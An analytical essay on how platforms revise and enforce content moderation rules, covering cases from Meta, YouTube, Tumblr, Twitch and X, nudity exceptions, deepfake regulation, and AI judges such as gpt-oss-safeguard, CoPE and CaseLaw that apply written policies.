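The Oversight Board wanted Meta to review every claim on a published schedule, perhaps every three or six months, and to record each change. If nobody reviews the list, Meta will eventually remove statements that are true or unsettled. But if the evidence changes at a random moment between six-monthly reviews, the list will be out of date for three months on average before Meta begins to adjust enforcement. Facebook's ban on the claim that COVID-19 was man-made lasted 15 weeks, and it could have lasted longer under six-monthly reviews.

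Each correction, however, changes how earlier removals look. Meta accepted the Board's suggestion to define "false" as false according to the best evidence available when it last re-evaluated the policy. By that definition, Meta was correct both to remove a post about a man-made virus in April 2021 and to allow the same post in June. The definition allows for uncertainty and protects reviewers from blame for what nobody knew. But it does not help a user whose post is still missing, who can reasonably ask why the company was so sure in April.

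Users may also doubt that a platform changed its rules because of evidence. Alphabet said in a 2025 letter that the Biden administration had pressed it about user content. Raskin replied that none of the 20 Alphabet employees the committee had interviewed described coercion. He suggested that the company was placating President Trump, whose lawsuit YouTube settled for $24.5 million within days of the letter. Both accounts have a political purpose, and officials can press a company without coercing it. Some of the people the change was meant to benefit were also unconvinced. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *Conservative content creators doubt YouTube’s free speech turnaround* includes the quote "just lip service."

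A platform can reduce these problems by removing only claims whose status is unlikely to change, such as the claim that drinking bleach cures COVID-19, which no foreseeable study will support. The origin of the virus was still under investigation when Facebook banned the claim that it was man-made, and a warning label would have been easier to reverse than a removal. But labels have limits too. Fact-checkers never reached the overwhelming majority of posts in Meta's queue, and in late 2022, 43% of Instagram users and 10% of Facebook users opened posts that Meta had covered with a warning screen. These limits are a reason to remove false cures that could kill someone, but they matter much less for unsettled questions about the past.

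### When official advice departs from the evidence

By 2026 the platforms had moved away from long lists of COVID-19 claims, but they still needed someone to decide what was false. Meta decided in 2025 to replace fact-checkers with "community notes", which users write and rate, according to MediaPost's *Jim Jordan Demands Input From Google About White House 'Censorship'*. YouTube bans medical misinformation that contradicts local health authorities' guidance and poses a serious risk of egregious harm. Its rule used to name the WHO as well.

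A rule written this way can change without the platform editing it. On November 19, 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed a vaccine safety page to say that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" is not based on evidence, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims*. The science hadn't changed, and KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty on Vaccines* (2025) notes that the scientific consensus for decades has been that vaccines don't cause autism.

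YouTube still lists the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism as an example of banned content. The CDC's new wording is weaker, stating only that a link has not been ruled out. But a video repeating that wording no longer contradicts the CDC, and YouTube's current policy doesn't let a reviewer in the United States turn to the WHO instead. YouTube warns that its policies may lag behind new guidance. A classifier trained on labels from before November 2025 would not reflect the CDC's current position, but it would still be right about vaccines.

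## Adult content rules and the problem of exceptions

Detecting nudity is probably among the easiest moderation tasks to automate, because whether a photograph shows a bare breast doesn't depend on a health agency's current advice. Meta already automates most of its nudity removals. The exceptions platforms make for health, art, protest and breastfeeding are harder to automate, because an image alone often doesn't show whether one of them applies.

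### Why a classifier finds nudity and misses the exception

Write v for an image and c for its context, which includes the caption, the account and the reason for posting. A typical nudity rule has the form

violation = N(v) and not E(v, c),

where N(v) is true if the image shows nudity and E(v, c) is true if an exception covers the post. An image classifier receives only v. If exceptions cover a share q of the posts that look alike to it, the most accurate score it can give all of them is 1 − q. Any threshold then removes either all of these posts or none.

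Suppose 1,000 posts show uncovered breasts in ways the classifier can't tell apart, and 20 of them are exempt because they are about breast cancer. The classifier scores every post 0.98, and the platform removes them all. Precision is 98%, yet the platform has wrongly removed every exempt post. Narrowing a rule can lower precision, and adding this exception does, but exempt posts are so rare here that the loss is too small to attract attention. A platform has to measure errors on exempt posts separately to find out whether an exception works.

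The share q also changes during the year, for example in October, which is Breast Cancer Awareness Month. If the 20 exempt posts become 100 and the other 980 stay the same, the classifier makes five times as many mistakes and its precision falls to about 91%, even though the rule hasn't changed.

Engineers can reduce these errors by giving the system some of the context, such as the caption or any words printed on the picture. A model that takes the policy text as input can apply an exception directly, though its decision may depend on where the exception appears in the policy. Neither approach helps when the post doesn't contain the fact that determines whether the exception applies.

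### Breast cancer posts on Instagram

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink picture with a Portuguese title saying it was about the signs of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples, with short descriptions. The user added no caption. A classifier trained to identify nudity in photos detected the post and removed it.

Facebook's nudity standard, which also governed Instagram, already allowed uncovered nipples for breast cancer awareness. According to the Oversight Board's January 2021 decision, *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the automated system that removed one such post failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top of the picture. The user appealed, but Facebook learned of the mistake only when the Board selected the case. The company restored the post in early December, after the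 awareness campaign had ended.

Facebook told the Board that it was irrelevant whether a machine or a person had removed the post. The Board disagreed, finding that enforcement by automation alone leads to over-enforcement, especially when the technology has a limited ability to process context. It added that inaccurate automation probably affects women most because the rules treat male and female nipples differently. Facebook also defended the nudity rule as a way to keep out child abuse images and intimate images shared without consent. The Board replied that separate policies cover both and that Facebook should enforce those directly.

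The published rules made the mistake harder to contest. Instagram's own guidelines allowed photos of mastectomy scars and breastfeeding but didn't mention breast cancer awareness. The removal notice cited only those guidelines, so the user had no reason to think an exception existed.

The Board asked the company to improve its detection of text on images, let users appeal automated nudity removals to a person, and continuously audit a representative sample of automated removals. Meta carried out the first request. It began using text to identify breast cancer context on Instagram in July 2021, according to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025). Over 30 days in early 2023, the change sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that the system would previously have removed.

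The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) cites a different figure from Meta, 1,000 posts between March 21 and April 18, 2023. The two periods overlap by only a week, so both figures may be right, but that would mean the daily rate fell by more than half. Both figures count posts sent to reviewers, so they don't show how many of those posts the reviewers left up or how many breast cancer posts the system still removed.

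Meanwhile, Meta widened the exception in June 2022, specifying that even visible genitals were acceptable in posts about a medical or health issue (Saliou, 2022, *Meta allows more nudity in a medical context*). If detection doesn't improve at the same time, a wider exception mainly increases the number of posts that the platform removes in violation of its own rules.

Meta kept making mistakes after the fix. In October and November 2024, it removed 15 more breast cancer posts by users in 11 countries, and it restored all of them after the Board raised the appeals. Five showed mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and four paired photographs with personal accounts of the disease. The Board says posts in both groups had hashtags such as #breastcancer or references to "Pink October", so their context was available as ordinary text. The Board doesn't say whether classifiers or reviewers made the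 original decisions, so better text detection might not have prevented every removal.

Meta declined to guarantee human review of appeals, saying that reviewers already handle most of them and that exceptions occur when capacity is short. The Board had repeated its request for that guarantee in *Breast Self Exam* (2024). It also considers that Meta never addressed the audit. An audit would provide an error rate, which can't be established from fifteen cases chosen from appeals. But a simple random sample would contain few exempt posts, so Meta would learn more by also sampling heavily from removed posts that mention a disease or treatment.

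### Measured nudity on Instagram

Exceptions also make prevalence harder to measure. Meta reported that the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose in the second quarter of 2025. It attributed the rise to better measurement and said actual views of violating content hadn't increased, but its announcement didn't give the size of the change.

A simple formula shows how this can happen:

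measured prevalence = s · P + f · X.

Here P is the share of views that go to forbidden nudity, and s is the proportion of those views that the measurement correctly counts as violations. X is the share of views that go to permitted nudity, and f is the proportion of those views that the measurement wrongly counts as violations.

In an invented example, P is 0.10% and f is zero. If s improves from 70% to 90%, measured prevalence rises from 0.07% to 0.09%, an increase of 29%, even though users see as much forbidden nudity as before. Better recognition of exceptions lowers f, which reduces measured prevalence. A more accurate method can therefore move the published figure in either direction.

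Meta's explanation is plausible. In the same report, it acknowledged that its changes had increased violent content on Facebook, so it wasn't dismissing every unwelcome number as a measurement effect. But Meta needed to apply the same method to both quarters to know that views of forbidden nudity were flat. Publishing that comparison would let outsiders check the claim.

### Tumblr's ban and partial reversal

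On December 3, 2018, the blogging platform Tumblr announced a ban on adult content, with exceptions, that it would begin enforcing on December 17. The digital rights group EFF called the policy confusing and broad, and said it seemed to be a reaction to the removal of Tumblr's app from Apple's store.

The ban covered photos, videos and GIFs of real human genitals or "female-presenting nipples", and any depiction of sex acts, including illustrations. The Irish outlet GCN quotes exceptions for breastfeeding, birth, health-related situations such as surgery, written erotica, and nudity connected with political or newsworthy speech. Another exception covered some artistic and educational content. So the same photograph could be allowed in a post about a protest and banned elsewhere.

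When Tumblr announced its ban on adult content, its chief executive, Jeff D'Onofrio, acknowledged that separating such content from a political protest with nudity, or from the statue of David, was "not simple at scale". Before the ban, Tumblr had allowed both pornography and nude art, so its moderators had had little reason to label them separately. The company would rely on automated tools, with people helping to train and check them, and it expected mistakes. The ban also applied to posts already on the site, which had been running since 2007. Tumblr promised to warn the people affected and let them appeal or save their content elsewhere.

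Users soon reported that the filter had flagged harmless posts. A writer for The Mary Sue recalls that it flagged fan art of the Marvel characters Tony Stark and Steve Rogers while pornographic bots kept sending friend requests. One user's experience isn't enough to show how often the filter was wrong, and an image filter might not check friend requests at all. The fan art is still a useful example because it apparently complied with the rule without needing an exception.

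Tumblr partly reversed the ban in early November 2022. According to The Independent's *Tumblr allows nudity back on its platform*, users could again post nudity and sexual themes if they applied a "Community Label", a tag that helps other users control what they see. Tumblr still banned depictions of explicit sex acts and content with an overt focus on genitals. Vice's *tumblr brings back nudity but not porn* reports that Tumblr had introduced the labels before it changed the rule.

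Tumblr's 2022 revision made classification easier. Under the 2018 rule, whether a nude image was allowed depended on why someone had posted it. The classifier now mainly has to distinguish nudity from sex acts, a difference that is usually visible. "Overt focus" still requires judgment, but most of the old exceptions became unnecessary once Tumblr allowed nudity in general.

### Twitch's 48 hours of artistic nudity

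The livestreaming site Twitch also used labels when it loosened its rules on December 13, 2023. Twitch called its earlier policy "overly punitive" toward artists, according to Passionfruit's *Twitch Will Now Allow ‘Artistic Nudity’ and Erotic Dances*. Streamers could now show drawn, animated or sculpted nudity if they applied a "Sexual Themes" label, but fictional sex acts remained forbidden.

Twitch relied heavily on streamers to label their own streams. It wouldn't suspend a streamer for failing to add a label, as esports.gg's *Changes to Twitch’s Content Policy and Content Classification Labels* explains. After warnings, Twitch would temporarily lock the correct label onto a repeat offender's stream.

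Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, analysed more than 3 million Twitch streams from March to December 2023 for *How accurate are Twitch’s new content classification labels?* (2024). Before Twitch introduced more specific labels in June, streamers had correctly marked about 85% of streams with sexual themes as mature, but only 48% of streams of mature-rated games. The new labels substantially improved accuracy. But a sexual-themes label doesn't show whether an image is a drawing or a photograph, and Twitch's new exception depended on that difference.

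Twitch withdrew the exception on December 15. Chief executive Dan Clancy said some of the new content had broken the rules but much of it had complied, Kotaku reports. Viewers objected to the permitted content, and Twitch shared their concerns. Clancy also said that AI could create realistic images and that digital art could be hard to distinguish from photography, according to Uproxx's *Does Twitch Allow NSFW Content?*.

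Twitch's replacement rule banned real and fictional nudity "regardless of the medium", except in mature-rated games. That exception is much easier to apply, because a platform can look up a game's rating. PC Gamer's *Twitch changes its mind about nude art after just 48 hours* notes that Twitch kept its other changes, including looser rules on dancing.

Relabelling old content, as Pinterest does, would probably not have helped Twitch predict the reaction. Few people stream nude art while a platform forbids it, so a sample of earlier streams would have contained little content that the new rules treated differently. The revision mainly changed what people chose to stream next. A trial with a limited group of artists would have given Twitch some evidence of this effect before it changed the rules for everyone.

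### AI-made sexual images and consent

Twitch could avoid deciding whether an image was real by banning both real and fake ones. A site that hosts legal pornography can't use that solution against sexual deepfakes, AI-made images that show a real person in a sexual situation. Two such images can look equally explicit when only one of the people shown consented. Consent is harder to check than a health or artistic purpose, which a caption may mention.

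In January 2026 Ofcom began investigating X, formerly Twitter, after reports that people were using its AI tool Grok to undress others in images and to create sexualised images of children. X could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever was greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X said that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, and it restricted the tool's photo editing. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that had found sexualised deepfakes still on xAI's Grok platform.

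Ofcom also changed the measures it expects of platforms generally. On May 18 it added a recommendation to its codes that certain sites and apps use hash matching to detect intimate images shared without consent, including explicit deepfakes (Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026)). The Independent reported that Ofcom had brought the decision forward to May, citing an urgent need to protect women and girls. Three weeks before the recommendation took effect on September 30, Ofcom (2026) opened an enforcement programme and warned that companies without hash matching would have to prove that their other measures worked.

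Match banks ignore who is posting an image and why, so they suit non-consensual intimate images better than they suit a nudity rule with exceptions. If a person never agreed to an intimate image, that is still true when strangers repost it, so the earlier judgment usually applies to the copies. According to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026), a match under the UK measures leads to a judgment about whether the content is illegal. That judgment is a chance to catch a wrong entry in the bank. But hash matching can't recognise a newly generated deepfake that nobody has added to a bank.

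US law relies on the person in the image to supply the missing information. Under the Take It Down Act, platforms must remove intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes and copies, within 48 hours of a request, according to a Federal Trade Commission notice reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). The commission sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, according to Newsroom America. By September it was telling people how to report platforms that missed the deadline (FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026)). The 48 hours start only after a victim finds and reports the image, so strangers may have been viewing it for much longer.

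Minnesota has banned "nudification" technology. This could stop images before anyone shares them, but a ban on a tool needs careful limits. xAI has sued to block the law, and Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, argues that it is far too broad and probably unconstitutional, although he condemns the apps.

In September 2026, the Oversight Board issued two decisions faulting Meta's protection of users from harmful deepfakes (MediaPost, *Meta Must Do More To Protect Users From Deepfakes*, 2026). The UK measures took effect only at the end of that month, so it is too early to tell whether they reduce the number of such images people see.

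### Rule, classifier or order of release

The Instagram failure was mainly one of enforcement, because Facebook already had the right exception. A system that correctly interpreted the picture's title would have left the post up. Waiting longer before enforcing the rule would not have helped, since similar mistakes were still occurring four years later. Human review of appeals could have corrected them even if the classifier had not improved.

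Twitch's main problem was the rule itself. Most of the streams that people objected to complied with it, so even a perfect classifier would have allowed them. AI-made images also made the rule harder to enforce, but reliable detection would still have left Twitch with content it didn't want.

Tumblr allowed two weeks between announcing its adult content ban and enforcing it, whereas YouTube can spend months preparing a policy before launch. More preparation would probably have prevented some of the filter's cruder errors, but an image classifier still could not have determined why someone had posted a nude photograph. Tumblr later introduced labels before permitting nudity again, which addressed both problems, although the approach depends on users labelling honestly.

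X restricted Grok's photo editing only after people had used it to make abusive sexual images. Ofcom, by contrast, published its hash-matching recommendation four and a half months before it took effect. That gave platforms enough time to install a matching system, but such a system can't detect new images, however much notice platforms get.

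## Models that read the policy when they judge

A trained classifier needs new labels before it can apply a revised rule. An AI judge is a language model that reads a policy and some content and returns a verdict. Policy-as-prompt means giving it the written policy each time it judges, instead of training the policy into it, so editing the text may be enough to change its verdicts.

An ordinary classifier computes its verdict from the post x and its weights w. An AI judge also takes r, the text of the rule:

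verdict = g(x, r; w).

If a platform replaces its policy text with a new version, the model's verdict can change while its weights stay the same. Meta's Few-Shot Learner took a policy description as input in 2021, though the research method behind it got much of its accuracy from labelled examples. The verdict may not change correctly, because the weights contain whatever the model learned in training about hate speech or nudity, and the model may apply those ideas even where the policy text differs from them.

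### OpenAI's procedure for revising a policy

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes how to write or revise a policy with help from a language model. Experts draft a guideline, then choose a few examples and label them according to it. GPT-4 reads the guideline and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' labels. The experts study the disagreements, ask GPT-4 to explain its reasoning, and clarify the parts of the guideline that caused confusion. They repeat the process until they are satisfied with the policy.

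Suppose a rule bans pictures of open wounds, and GPT-4 marks a photograph of an operation as a violation, although the experts meant to allow such photographs. GPT-4's explanation may show that the rule doesn't mention surgery. The experts then add an exception and run the whole set again to check whether the change affected other labels.

OpenAI says this shortens the cycle of policy changes from months to hours, but it doesn't describe a revision that it timed. The claim is plausible for drafting and labelling. GPT-4 can label hundreds of examples in minutes, whereas YouTube can spend a few months testing draft guidelines on moderators. But the enforcement lag also includes the time staff take to decide what the rule should be, and old entries stay in match banks until someone removes them.

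For large volumes of content, OpenAI suggests using GPT-4's labels to fine-tune a much smaller model. If that model doesn't read the policy, every revision again requires retraining. GPT-4 can supply the labels quickly, which removes the slowest step, but retraining can still change verdicts on posts that the revision doesn't affect.

Experts can also miss a model's misunderstanding of the policy if they test it on only a small set of examples. Suppose they draw 200 examples from ordinary posts, and a revision changes the correct label of 2% of them. Only four examples test the revision. If GPT-4 misapplies it a third of the time, it has a (2/3)⁴, or about 20%, chance of getting all four right. Experts can avoid this by choosing most of their examples from posts the revision affects.

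Rewriting a policy until GPT-4 agrees with the experts also tailors the wording to GPT-4. Some clarifications will help any reader, but another model may interpret the same sentence differently. OpenAI warns that training can introduce biases into a model's judgments and that people need to keep monitoring the results.

### An open model that accepts any policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025), the model takes a policy and the content to classify, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. It comes in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, and anyone can download and modify it.

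The model is an open version of Safety Reasoner, a tool OpenAI uses on its own products. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching experts' judgments on policy labelling tasks. The company says it can now update a policy in production faster than it could retrain a classifier, though it gives no figure. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power.

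OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the online safety organisation ROOST, recommends that a policy for the model include definitions, separate lists of what breaks the rule and what doesn't, and four to six short examples near the boundary. It advises writers to avoid words such as "generally" and to state which rule takes precedence when rules conflict. It also suggests running a revised policy on content before rolling it out. This produces something like Pinterest's policy delta within hours, but it measures how the model interprets the revision, which may differ from what the policy team intended.

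Length is a more serious constraint. Early testing suggested that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens, roughly 300 to 450 English words, although the model can produce reasonable output with about 10,000 tokens. Adding more policies to the same prompt lowers accuracy. Facebook's Known Questions document alone ran to 15,000 words, or about 20,000 tokens. A platform with guidance that long has to condense it first, and the judge won't apply any exception left out of the shorter version.

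A policy is ordinary text, so one organisation can write it for others to use. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduces ready-made policies that developers can give to the model.

OpenAI's technical report, *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), gives the scores for both sizes. In its main test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the experts' labels for all of them. The larger open model got 46.3% of items right and the smaller got 43.6%. Safety Reasoner got 52.2%, and GPT-5 with reasoning, a general-purpose model, got 43.2%.

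These scores are low partly because the test is strict. If there were ten policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would get all ten right on 46.3% of items. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown.

Another test used public examples that OpenAI had labelled by 2022, and both open models reached an F1 score of 82.9%. OpenAI first had to adapt one of its current policies to account for changes since then, because a model that correctly applied the current text would have been marked wrong where the labels were outdated. Neither test compared results on the same items before and after a policy change, so the scores measure accuracy under a given policy but not how well the models adapt to a new one.

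OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A platform could therefore use gpt-oss-safeguard just after revising its policy and switch to a classifier once it has enough new labels. The reasoning that comes with each verdict can help experts find unclear sentences in the policy, but OpenAI warns that this reasoning may contain language that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt.

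The model is also too slow and expensive to run on every post. OpenAI handles this by using small, fast classifiers to select content on a relevant subject, and sends only that content to Safety Reasoner. When a platform widens a rule, such a filter can miss newly forbidden posts. Suppose the filter passes 95% of the posts that broke the old rule but only 20% of the newly forbidden ones, and the model correctly identifies 90% of the violations it receives. The system then catches about 86% of the old violations and 18% of the new ones. Improving the policy text can't raise the second figure above 20%, because the other newly forbidden posts never reach the model.

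### Training a model on contradictory policies

A model that has learned what people usually call hate speech may apply that meaning even when the policy in its prompt defines the term differently. *CoPE* describes a training method meant to prevent this. Each training example consists of a policy, a text and a label, and the same text can have opposite labels under different policies. The model, which the company Zentropi developed with researchers at Stanford, has nine billion parameters and answers with a 0 or 1.

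For each subject, the researchers wrote a moderately strict policy and four variants, from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects, they also made three to five smaller variations of each, for instance by removing one protected group. This gave about 15 to 25 policies for a subject, each with its own labels for the same texts.

A model that ignores the policy can't do well on such data. If three out of five policies forbid a text, answering "violation" every time is right 60% of the time, and no method based on the text alone can do better. A model can learn to label texts that every policy forbids without reading the policy, so the method needs many texts whose label depends on the policy.

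The policies must also leave little room for interpretation, because a vague policy would let the model succeed by relying on common assumptions. *CoPE* requires that people who apply a policy independently agree with an F1 score of at least 0.9. In practice, the researchers measured agreement between automated labels. They wrote a policy, asked the language model Claude 3 Opus to rephrase it, and labelled texts under both versions with SafetyKit, a moderation tool based on GPT-4. They reviewed the texts with conflicting labels, clarified the policy and repeated the process until agreement exceeded 0.9.

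This saved a great deal of manual labelling, and the conflicting labels showed which passages were unclear. But if GPT-4 misread both versions in the same way, the labels matched and the text was unlikely to be rechecked. Meeting the 0.9 threshold therefore shows that the tool interpreted a policy consistently, but is weaker evidence that people would.

The table compares CoPE's results with those of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model.

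| Subject | CoPE precision | CoPE recall | CoPE F1 | GPT-4o F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89% | 93% | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech, outside test set | 80% | 88% | 84% | 84% |
| Toxic speech | 93% | 87% | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 96% | 83% | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 83% | 93% | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 69% | 78% | 73% | 30% |

CoPE did worst on harassment, where nearly a third of the texts it flagged were harmless. The researchers don't know whether inconsistent data or the difficulty of the subject caused this. One possible reason is that harassment often depends on who is addressing whom and what happened before, which a single text may not reveal. GPT-4o flagged no harmless texts in this category but found only 17% of the violations. The *CoPE* paper also covers violent threats and drug sales but gives no separate scores for them.

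These results show that a small model can match a much larger one from the previous year at this task. The comparison models all date from 2024, so we can't tell from the results how CoPE would compare with current ones. CoPE answers in under a fifth of a second on a single processor, so a platform can run it on many more posts than it could with a large reasoning model, and needs to rely less on filters.

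The researchers tested CoPE on texts and policy variations left out of training. The variations covered the same subjects in the same format as the training policies, and all the tests were in English. The scores are good evidence that CoPE can handle a familiar kind of revision, such as a stricter definition of hate speech, but weaker evidence that it can handle a rule on an unfamiliar subject. The researchers also avoided policies that required judging whether a claim was true or what its author intended. That excludes most misinformation rules, as well as nudity exceptions that depend on a post's purpose.

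### Searching the policy for the relevant passage

A platform doesn't have to condense a long policy if the system can search it. *Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025) describes the Contextual Policy Engine, a system from the company Contextual AI. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means finding relevant passages and giving them to a language model before it answers. The system splits the policy into passages, finds and ranks those most relevant to a post, and gives the best ones to the model, which returns a verdict, the type of violation and an explanation. When the policy changes, staff only have to replace the document.

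Searching the policy can also cause errors. If a rule is in one section and its exception in another, the search engine may retrieve only the rule, and the model will misjudge the post even if it interprets the rule correctly. Willats and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval can become a bottleneck when a policy is long.

The researchers tested policy revisions with HateCheck, a set of short sentences built from templates in which the target group can be changed. They created 354 hateful and 106 non-hateful sentences about each of three groups that hate speech rules often leave out: Trump voters, homeless people and furries, a subculture whose members identify with animal characters. After they added the three groups to the policy's list of protected identities, the engine reached an F1 score of 0.972 on the new sentences.

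That score doesn't show that the edit had any effect. OpenAI's moderation tool, with all its categories of harm counted, scored 0.968 on the same sentences, though nobody had changed its policy. A system that called every sentence hateful would have scored 0.87.

Removing a group from the list gives much better evidence. When Trump voters were on the list, the engine flagged 333 of the 354 attacks on them. After the researchers removed them, it flagged at most 13, so at least 320 verdicts, or 90% of the total, changed as intended. For attacks on furries and homeless people, at least about 97% changed.

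But the edits also affected groups that were still protected. When the researchers exempted furries, the engine detected 86% of attacks on Trump voters, down from 94%, and wrongly flagged 26 of 106 harmless sentences about them, up from 16. Exempting homeless people lowered detection of attacks on Trump voters to 85%. Willats and colleagues suspect that definitions or terms in the policy overlapped, but didn't test this. A platform that edits one clause should retest the others.

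Adding or removing a name is also about the simplest revision possible. Meta's 2025 change to which crimes users may accuse migrants of would be harder to apply, because a system like the engine would have to retrieve both the list of attacks in each tier and the statement that migrants are protected only from Tier 1.

### Changing the labels of past cases

Lu and colleagues leave the policy text out of the judging altogether. Their system, CaseLaw, which decides by a vote among similar past cases, works in four steps:

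1. A model called NoteCap turns the post into a structured description, with quotations of risky passages, the main claim, the topic and the type of expression.
2. A second model converts the description into a vector, and the system finds the 16 cases in its library with the most similar vectors.
3. Each retrieved case i has its own threshold, τᵢ. It votes for its current label only if its similarity to the post, sᵢ, is at least τᵢ.
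4. The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. If no case reaches its threshold, a person decides.

Suppose 11 of the 16 retrieved cases reach their thresholds, seven labeled "medium risk" and four labeled "low risk". The post gets a medium-risk verdict. If a new exemption then covers four of the seven medium-risk cases, moderators relabel those four "low risk", and the same post gets a low-risk verdict by eight votes to three. Lu and colleagues trained NoteCap on 100,000 annotated posts and then froze it, so neither model changes when the rule changes.

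Relabelling a case affects only posts similar enough to retrieve it, whereas retraining a classifier can change verdicts on any post. Retrieval was also consistent when Lu and colleagues ran NoteCap five times on 5,000 posts, with the same five most similar cases found for each post every time. When GPT-6.1-sol, a general OpenAI model, wrote the descriptions instead, those cases varied for 11.6% of safe posts and 7.6% of risky ones.

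In the test on 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women, simulated exemptions changed 10,000 labels. The table gives average precision over the four risk levels and shows whether each method received the new labels. Class-RAG, an earlier method, gives a fine-tuned model the policy and similar labelled examples.

| Method | Before | After | Updated for the new rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% | 82.9% | Yes, case labels and related data |
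| Class-RAG | 79.5% | 66.0% | Not stated |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% | 65.1% | Not stated |
| Prompt with examples from a fixed library | 64.9% | 54.1% | No, old labels kept by design |
| Prompt with policy information only | 49.8% | 45.9% | Not stated |

The comparison was probably unequal. Neither the paper nor its appendices report that the fine-tuned model or Class-RAG received the revised labels, and the precision of both fell by about as much as expected if they had kept applying the old rule. CaseLaw led the fine-tuned model by 7 points before the revision and 18 points after it. Retraining the fine-tuned model on the new labels might well have reversed most of that increase. The test is good evidence that CaseLaw can use new labels without training, but it doesn't show how much better CaseLaw is than a retrained classifier.

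The method in the last row is the closest to policy-as-prompt. Its precision fell by only four points, but it started very low, and the test used one fairly small model. This evidence is too weak to judge whether reading the policy works better than voting on past cases.

Lu and colleagues suggest that moderators relabel the library after a revision by finding affected cases through keywords and similarity to examples of the changed content, then checking each one. They don't say how long this would take or what it would cost, but their other figures allow a rough estimate of the time. Because the exemptions only lowered risk levels, moderators could skip cases already labelled safe. In a library of 40,000 cases divided evenly between the four levels, that leaves 30,000. Twenty moderators, the number who labelled the dataset, would need five weeks at 300 cases each per week, or one week at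 the 1,500 decisions a week that a reviewer made at Facebook's Phoenix site.

A perfect search would reduce the work to the roughly 8,000 cases whose labels change, but any case an imperfect search missed would still count toward the old label. Moderators could also cut the work to an eighth by using a smaller library of 5,000 cases, but in the researchers' tests this lowered the F1 score from 83.8% to 72.3%.

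The library may also need rebalancing if a revision moves many cases from one label to another, because the larger group can dominate the votes. F1 fell by two points when the most common label had twice as many cases as the rarest, and by 14.5 points when it had eight times as many. Lu and colleagues set the thresholds using posts labelled under the applicable policy, so staff may have to relabel those posts as well after a major revision.

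Relabelling gradually is still easier with CaseLaw than with a classifier, because each corrected case affects verdicts immediately, while a classifier has to be retrained before new labels have any effect. Moderators using CaseLaw can therefore start with the most common kinds of post.

The frozen descriptions limit which rules the system can apply. One exemption covers legal information, but only if the post doesn't connect it to real events. If NoteCap's description left out such a connection, an exempt post and a forbidden one would look the same, and relabelling couldn't separate them. A stricter rule, which the researchers didn't test, would also require moderators to search the safe cases.

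### Meta's move to AI review

Meta is replacing human review with language models on a far larger scale than in any of these experiments. Meta (2026) said in March that it would introduce the new systems wherever they consistently outperformed its existing methods. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the systems were built on large language models. In early tests, they found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta's earlier systems covered about 80 languages.

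By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The Financial Times reported that Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year (cited in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*).

Meta's models learn from more than policy text. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that the company trained them partly on reviewers' past decisions on appeals. After a policy revision, some of those decisions reflect an old rule, as old labels do in a classifier's training data. The article also reports that Meta told employees to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Changing the model can alter verdicts even if the policy stays the same, so a rule change made at the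 same time would be hard to evaluate.

Meta says in a statement quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) that its new systems make on average 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. If human reviewers got 8% of decisions wrong, as audits at the Phoenix site suggested in early 2019, 13% fewer mistakes would lower the error rate to about 7%. At Meta's scale, that would prevent many mistakes. But the statement gives only averages, so accuracy could have fallen for some rules or languages.

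Employees who spoke to the Guardian said the systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts they should have left up. Users also found it harder to get mistakes corrected. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper's report that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. These accounts are compatible with Meta's averages, because the new systems could make fewer mistakes overall while the remaining mistakes affect certain users more, with fewer people left to correct them.

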